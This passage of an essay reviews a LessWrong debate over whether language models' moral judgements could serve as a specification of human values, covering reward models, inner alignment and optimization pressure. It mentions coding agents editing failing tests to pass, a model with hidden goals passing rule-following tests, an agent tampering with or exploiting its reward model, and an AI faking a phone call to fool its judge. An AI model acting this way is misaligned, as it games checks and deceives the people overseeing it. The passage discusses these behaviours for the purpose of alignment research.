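Vojta Kovarik strongly defended the view that alignment "was never about getting the AI to predict human preferences", but gave Turner an answer that conceded much more than Yudkowsky's. Kovarik thought that current language models do care about people's preferences and their own guardrails, and that the problem is to make powerful AIs care robustly. An AI that cared robustly wouldn't also care about other things, such as the accuracy of its predictions. It would apply its values correctly in new situations instead of simply seeking approval, and it would keep them under much heavier optimization, for example when a model runs for a long time as part of an agent that actually works.

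Kovarik's version is easier to test, because robustness comes in degrees. Kovarik said one thing that would change their mind was a language model that users couldn't trick into breaking its rules, even without separate filters on its inputs or outputs. But a model with a hidden goal might pass that test by refusing every forbidden request to keep its trainers satisfied, and a model with good motives might fail it by believing a clever story, as honest people sometimes do.

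Cases where a model acts against something it can plainly state are also informative. Coding agents sometimes make a failing test pass by editing the test. If the user then asked the agent whether they had wanted this, and it correctly answered no, that would show that the agent could tell what the user wanted but that this judgement hadn't controlled its action. This is the gap that Yudkowsky and Bensinger describe, though on a small scale and without any plan to deceive.

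If an agent edited tests to make them pass, that wouldn't show what it was after. The agent might want a passing result and be indifferent to the user. Training might have reinforced a habit of editing tests, which the agent now follows without consulting its judgement, as 1a3orn's account of reinforced behaviour would suggest. Or the agent might care about the user's wishes, but too weakly to give up an easy success, which would fit Kovarik's view. Changing the situation could help distinguish these explanations. If the agent goes on editing tests when it gains nothing by doing so, habit is the likelier explanation. If a plain instruction to leave the tests alone stops it, the user's wishes have at least some influence, unless the agent obeys only because it expects someone to check.

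Good behaviour is ambiguous in the same way. When Barnett looked back at *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he illustrated the old fear with an AI that is told to "make as many paperclips as you can" and does so without regard for the people and the environment it destroys. How language models behave is evidence against that fear. It is weaker evidence against the possibility of an AI like Bensinger's, which wants digits of pi but would also make a sensible number of paperclips for as long as that suited it.

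Commenters disagreed about how far such evidence applies to more powerful systems. One suggested that MIRI's side would expect ordinary engineering to fail once AI systems make plans that people can't supervise. The commenter gallabytes asked whether developers would then need new techniques or only new models trained with the old ones. Gallabytes argued that deep learning has an advantage because developers can test a method on small models and then on a smooth range of larger ones. If the same method works at every size, alignment remains an engineering problem. But a method that works only because people can check the results could pass all those tests and still fail at the size where people can no longer check them, so the useful experiments make checking difficult while the models are still weak.

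## Whether a model's moral judgements can serve as a specification of values

Barnett claimed that developers had gained a function they could query and use, but his post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, says little about how they would use it. In the comments, other users pressed him for a plan and objected to the function itself.

### A short instruction and a phone call

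The LessWrong user TekhneMakre restated the dispute as one about the size of a target. In this version, Yudkowsky argues that human values are so complicated that an AI won't come to care about them by luck. Barnett argues that roughly those values can now be specified by a very short message, a piece of code that calls GPT and asks it what is good. Barnett called this a reasonably accurate summary, especially of his own side.

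The message is short only because it is sent to an enormous model. Linch compared the situation to receiving, in 2000, a 100-line Python program that specified human values perfectly. Anyone who had solved inner alignment could then train a superintelligence to optimize for the program's output. Linch thought that by 2023 people had a looser version of this program somewhere in GPT-4's weights, one that judges about as well as a person at the 85th percentile and handles almost any input not designed to fool it. Another commenter put GPT-4 at about 1,000 times the size of the human genome, which Yudkowsky had treated as the source of human values. If Yudkowsky was right, it's no surprise that a network this large has room for them.

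Bensinger replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction. He added that phoning a moral philosopher, or the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, wouldn't solve part of the alignment problem either. For GPT-4 to be very good news, he wrote, someone needs a specific way of using it to solve part of that problem.

This is a good reply to the claim about length. Anyone could have written "ask a decent person" into a program decades ago, so if GPT-4 helps, it must do something that the person on the phone can't.

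One candidate is the volume of judgements a model can supply. Suppose that training an agent takes ten million judgements and a person needs 30 seconds for each. One person would need about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work, whereas developers can run many copies of a model at once. A commenter called Writer thought that training a system faster and for longer in this way could be decisive.

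Lauro Langosco had noted that people could always try to specify values by pointing at a human. Langosco said that a simple function Q(observation, action) would be a real advance if choosing the action with the highest Q led to good outcomes for humans. Writer, replying to Langosco, suspected that a future GPT could supply roughly this, since it could score far more cases than any human adviser. But having many scores doesn't meet Langosco's condition, because the highest-scoring action may be one that the model has scored wrongly.

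Other commenters thought the phone was the wrong comparison. One wrote that consulting a language model could be like calling someone as clever as you who is plugged directly into your brain. A person on the phone lacks the context for a decision, couldn't take it all in, and thinks too slowly to be consulted every time. A model built into the planner could draw on the planner's own knowledge.

This works only if the judge keeps up with the planner. If developers freeze the judge and go on training the planner, the planner may learn things that the judge hasn't. If they train both, they have to keep the judge's standards from shifting. One commenter who liked the idea of building AI from parts that already understand human values admitted that pointing at those values is hard for now, because researchers have poor tools for reading and steering networks.

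Someone else suggested, apparently as a joke, that the code might end up querying GPT for what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks is good. Whoever trains the model can influence what it labels good, though.

### Kokotajlo's version of the plan

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, tried to write down what Barnett was proposing. His version had four steps:

1. Ask a future GPT whether a given outcome is good or bad.
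2. Use its answers as a reward model.
3. Train an agent by reinforcement learning on all sorts of tasks, with the reward model grading the immediate results of each attempt. The agent might itself be a further-trained copy of the same GPT, so that the two share their knowledge and concepts.
4. Assume that someone has solved inner alignment, and fix the remaining bugs and any drift in values.

Barnett hesitated to endorse this exact sequence. He hadn't meant OpenAI's models in particular, he expected engineers to change a great deal, and he hoped a better plan would turn up. But he said it was basically his proposal, and he gave the general strategy a greater than 50% chance of working to his satisfaction.

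He was talking about AI at a broadly human level. For superintelligence, he thought people would still have to solve scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work humans can't easily check, partly because a human-level specification of values might produce strange bugs when a system optimized it to the extreme. He hoped that millions of human-level AIs with good values would help with this.

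Kokotajlo asked what the agent would have learned to want by the end of step 4. It might want whatever the reward model scores highly, whatever the reward model would score highly if it were working normally, or whatever is good for people. Suppose the agent could tamper with the reward model so that it gave everything the highest score. An agent that wanted only high scores would do it, but an agent with either of the other goals would have no reason to.

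Barnett took the goal to be satisfying a reward model that is working normally. Kokotajlo then imagined an agent with this goal reading a paper that contains an adversarial example, a piece of text that makes the reward model give a high score to something harmful. The reward model would still be working normally, since nobody had tampered with it, so the agent would produce the text even after training had ended, while an agent that cared about people would not.

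Barnett described inner alignment as getting an AI to keep following its objectives in situations unlike its training. By analogy, a child who learns that murder is wrong should still not want to murder anyone after growing up and gaining power over others. Kokotajlo replied that AI systems had been carrying objectives over to new inputs for years, but that they can do so in many ways and nobody knows how to pin down the way people want. Training an AI to have the right objectives, and to keep them far outside its training data, sounded to him like "basically the whole alignment problem".

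He seems to be mostly right, though the quality of the judge still matters. A rough reward model would be enough if developers could make an agent care about people even where the reward model errs. But if they can only make the agent satisfy the reward model, every flaw in the reward model becomes a flaw in the agent's goal. Barnett chose this second kind of goal, so he needs an excellent judge as well as a solution to inner alignment. Kokotajlo thought such a goal could plausibly be enough for safety, but he was sceptical and wanted to see the argument spelled out.

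Developers now do something close to the early steps. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judges answers against written principles that the company calls a constitution. Barnett was therefore right that developers could turn a model's judgements into a training signal. But grading an answer is easier than grading an outcome, because the model can read the whole answer, while a plan's effects may be hidden or years away.

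### When an agent optimizes against the judge

Writer thought the central objection to the function from MIRI's side was that a model trained on human ratings gives the answers that would earn a thumbs-up, so its verdicts are still a proxy for human values. On this view, the problem of specifying values moves to the procedure developers use to train the model's answers. Writer could also imagine Barnett responding that GPT-4's answers are fine in practice and will get better, and thought that a more advanced model might well supply a good value function.

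Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made a similar objection in a draft he posted in the thread. He thought GPT-4 was decent at predicting the preferences people would consciously express without much time to think, and that for now these look a lot like common-sense morality. Under much stronger optimization, he expected the problem of the literal genie, which grants a wish as worded rather than as intended, to return in a different form.

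Even if a judge is right almost every time, maximizing its scores can be dangerous. In an invented example, a sound plan is worth 100 and the judge scores it 100. One plan in 10,000 has a hidden flaw that makes it worth −100, but the judge scores it 150. An agent draws plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score.

| Plans considered | Chance of choosing a flawed plan | Average score | Average real value |
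|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 105 | 81 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 132 | −26 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 150 | −100 |

Every row uses the same judge, and only the amount of searching changes. In a spot check of random plans, the judge would be right 99.99% of the time. But as the amount of searching increases, the scores rise while the actual results collapse.

Real reward models have a similar weakness. Langosco cited 2022 work by Gao and colleagues to argue that developers get gibberish if they optimize too hard against a language model's scores. In the table, avoiding this means stopping after the first row or two. Langosco added that humans would also fail under that much optimization, so the weakness isn't unique to models, but it is still a problem for the plan.

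How much this matters depends on how common the flaws are and how hard the agent searches, and the table assumes both. The essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that image classifiers fall for adversarial examples that wouldn't fool a person, but argues that they can still be reliable enough. That seems right for a classifier that sorts ordinary photographs, but it is less reassuring for a reward model, because training pushes the agent towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake.

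David Scott Krueger suggested that an AI whose values differ slightly from a human's might be safe as a chatbot but not as a robot, because a robot has many more opportunities to exploit the difference. Linch was fairly optimistic that a system with good values in text would also do well outside text.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought that verbal answers were the wrong target, however accurate they were. He imagined a predictor with practically unlimited computing power that simulates the physics of the universe from a vast number of starting points. It keeps the simulations that match its data and uses them to predict the next piece of text. This predictor would answer moral questions at least as well as GPT-4, but its internals would contain only low-level physics. Finding "human values" in them would be no easier than finding them in the physics of the real world. He concluded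 that good answers are almost no evidence that a system contains a concept of human values that anyone could make its goal.

Barnett's plan doesn't need such a concept in the judge, because it uses the answers themselves. Wentworth has to rely on his other claim to oppose the plan, that everyone dies if people optimize hard for humans' verbal yes or no. He argued that a lot of optimization would build up even if the first systems were only slightly better than humans, because they would help design their successors, which would design further successors. This is plausible, but it assumes that nobody corrects the target along the way.

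One commenter thought Barnett's main intuition was that the model with the decent moral sense also does the acting, rather than serving as a separate judge. On this reading, no planner is searching for high scores, so the problem in the table doesn't arise. But the approach relies on models continuing to behave well because they imitate people, and dxu thought the reinforcement learning behind o1 had undermined this.

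### Is human-level judgement good enough?

Vaniver agreed that GPT-4 was "pretty good" at extracting preferences from human data, but thought that AI would have to meet a much higher standard for things to go well, and that the problem gets harder as AI gains capability and influence. Vaniver took CEV and MIRI's talk of philosophical competence as evidence that MIRI had always asked for more than human-level judgement.

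Barnett replied by quoting Yudkowsky's own standard. Yudkowsky had said that when he called alignment lethally difficult, he meant that people were not on course to build a powerful AI that would refrain from killing literally everyone. He was not talking about perfect alignment, or about moral dilemmas on which fairly reasonable people disagree. Almost any adult's moral judgement is good enough to reject killing everyone. Barnett also asked why Yudkowsky would rather enhance human intelligence than build AI from scratch, since enhanced humans wouldn't have superhuman moral judgement either.

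He then asked whether a very moral and intelligent human who became godlike would destroy the world. Vaniver replied "Probably yes", but added that some level of morality and intelligence would presumably be enough to prevent it. A good neighbour isn't necessarily a good judge or a good general, and people have thought very little about how to be a good god-emperor, who would have to leave others free while preventing catastrophes. Vaniver understood Yudkowsky to see enhancing humans as risky but the least bad option, and added that people's experience teaching values to humans would probably carry over better to enhanced humans than to AIs.

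Barnett has the stronger argument about morality. GPT-4 doesn't need better moral judgement than its users to recognize that human extinction is bad. But even a modest goal can require a highly capable judge to tell whether it has been met. One commenter imagined asking a more capable AI to rescue your mother. The AI might just tell you that she is fine and simulate a phone call from her. A judge with ordinary values would condemn this if it knew the call was fake, but it might not know and give the call full marks.

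Bensinger didn't think the standard of moral judgement was the crux either. He estimated that making a superintelligence corrigible takes far less information than making it behave like a trustworthy human, which takes far less than CEV. He would be satisfied with an AI that developed the technology for scanning and simulating human brains and then shut itself down, and such an AI might never need to think about anything outside one room.

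He worried that even corrigibility takes a lot of information, that training for competence works against it, and that nobody can safely give an AI practice at being a superintelligence that could destroy the world but doesn't. GPT-4's good answers to moral questions do little to address these worries.

A similar argument has since come up about Claude's constitution. One critic asked whether Claude has the correct position on population ethics (how to compare futures with different numbers of people) and how anyone would know. The critic later accepted that an AI's values needn't be perfect, and would have settled for human-level goodness if Claude were certain never to hold much power.

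### Everyday judgements and CEV

Soares thought Barnett was looking at the wrong ability. He said the hard part is "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", and he didn't think anyone could do that by answering many ethical dilemmas as well as a human. He contrasted this with knowing that you should call 911 when Alice is in labour and needs to get to hospital, but your car has a flat tyre.

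Barnett presumed that ordinary people could single out such concepts, and claimed that GPT-4 nearly could too. Soares said they couldn't, at least not directly or in a form that anyone could connect to a superintelligent optimizer. Barnett asked whether he meant that nobody could do it or that only extraordinary people could. Soares answered that sufficiently careful humans could do it indirectly, by specifying a way to work out what is good instead of stating the answer. CEV is a proposal of this kind.

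Barnett had asked for a prediction of something humans could do that models still couldn't by, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on data up to 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the next generation of models to come up with anything like CEV or the related proposals of Nick Beckstead and Paul Christiano. He admitted that this tested the relevant ability only tangentially, though success would be some evidence that a model could think deep, new thoughts on the subject.

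This test asks too much of Barnett's claim, since nearly everyone alive in 1990 would have failed it and Barnett was promising only ordinary human judgement. Soares's more useful point is that a model might pass by recommending indirection and still be the wrong thing to point a superintelligence at. If a superintelligence pursued whatever GPT's imitation of a human would conclude after long reflection, small errors in how the imitation does philosophy could grow into large differences in the conclusion.

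One commenter who had read the whole discussion thought the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett and most of the other commenters meant what people say when asked about their values or what they would do in various situations. MIRI meant something like the output of CEV. GPT-4 can supply everyday judgements, as can a random person. Working out CEV would require inventing new moral concepts and arguments, which the commenter thought was about as hard as original science and far beyond GPT-4. The commenter also wasn't sure that CEV was a coherent definition of anything.

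Asking a model to work out the ideal doesn't avoid this problem. Hairyfigment, another commenter, considered asking a language model what we would want if we were smarter. People use words like "smarter" inconsistently, and almost none of the cases that matter have ever existed. We would have to hope that the model picked the meaning we intend.

Barnett accepted that the full problem, as Yudkowsky imagined it, required something like CEV, but pointed out that Yudkowsky advised against attempting this first. Arbital recommends starting with an AI that performs limited tasks, and suggests that describing a task such as "cure cancer", including the requirement not to kill patients or cause other side effects, might be simpler than describing everything people value. Even so, according to Arbital, this change might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Barnett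 saw GPT-4 as substantial progress on the smaller problem, because it does what users mean, points out ambiguities and completes limited tasks safely.

Barnett's case is strongest when the first powerful systems are given a limited task. Soares also wanted to begin with such a task and leave the long-term future until people were no longer under time pressure, so neither of them needed those systems to have a complete account of what is good. A model judging plans for a cancer project would mostly need everyday values and the ability to recognize plans that only look safe. GPT-4's answers are good evidence that a model can recognize a patient's death as a bad result, but much weaker evidence that it would notice when a plan conceals that result.
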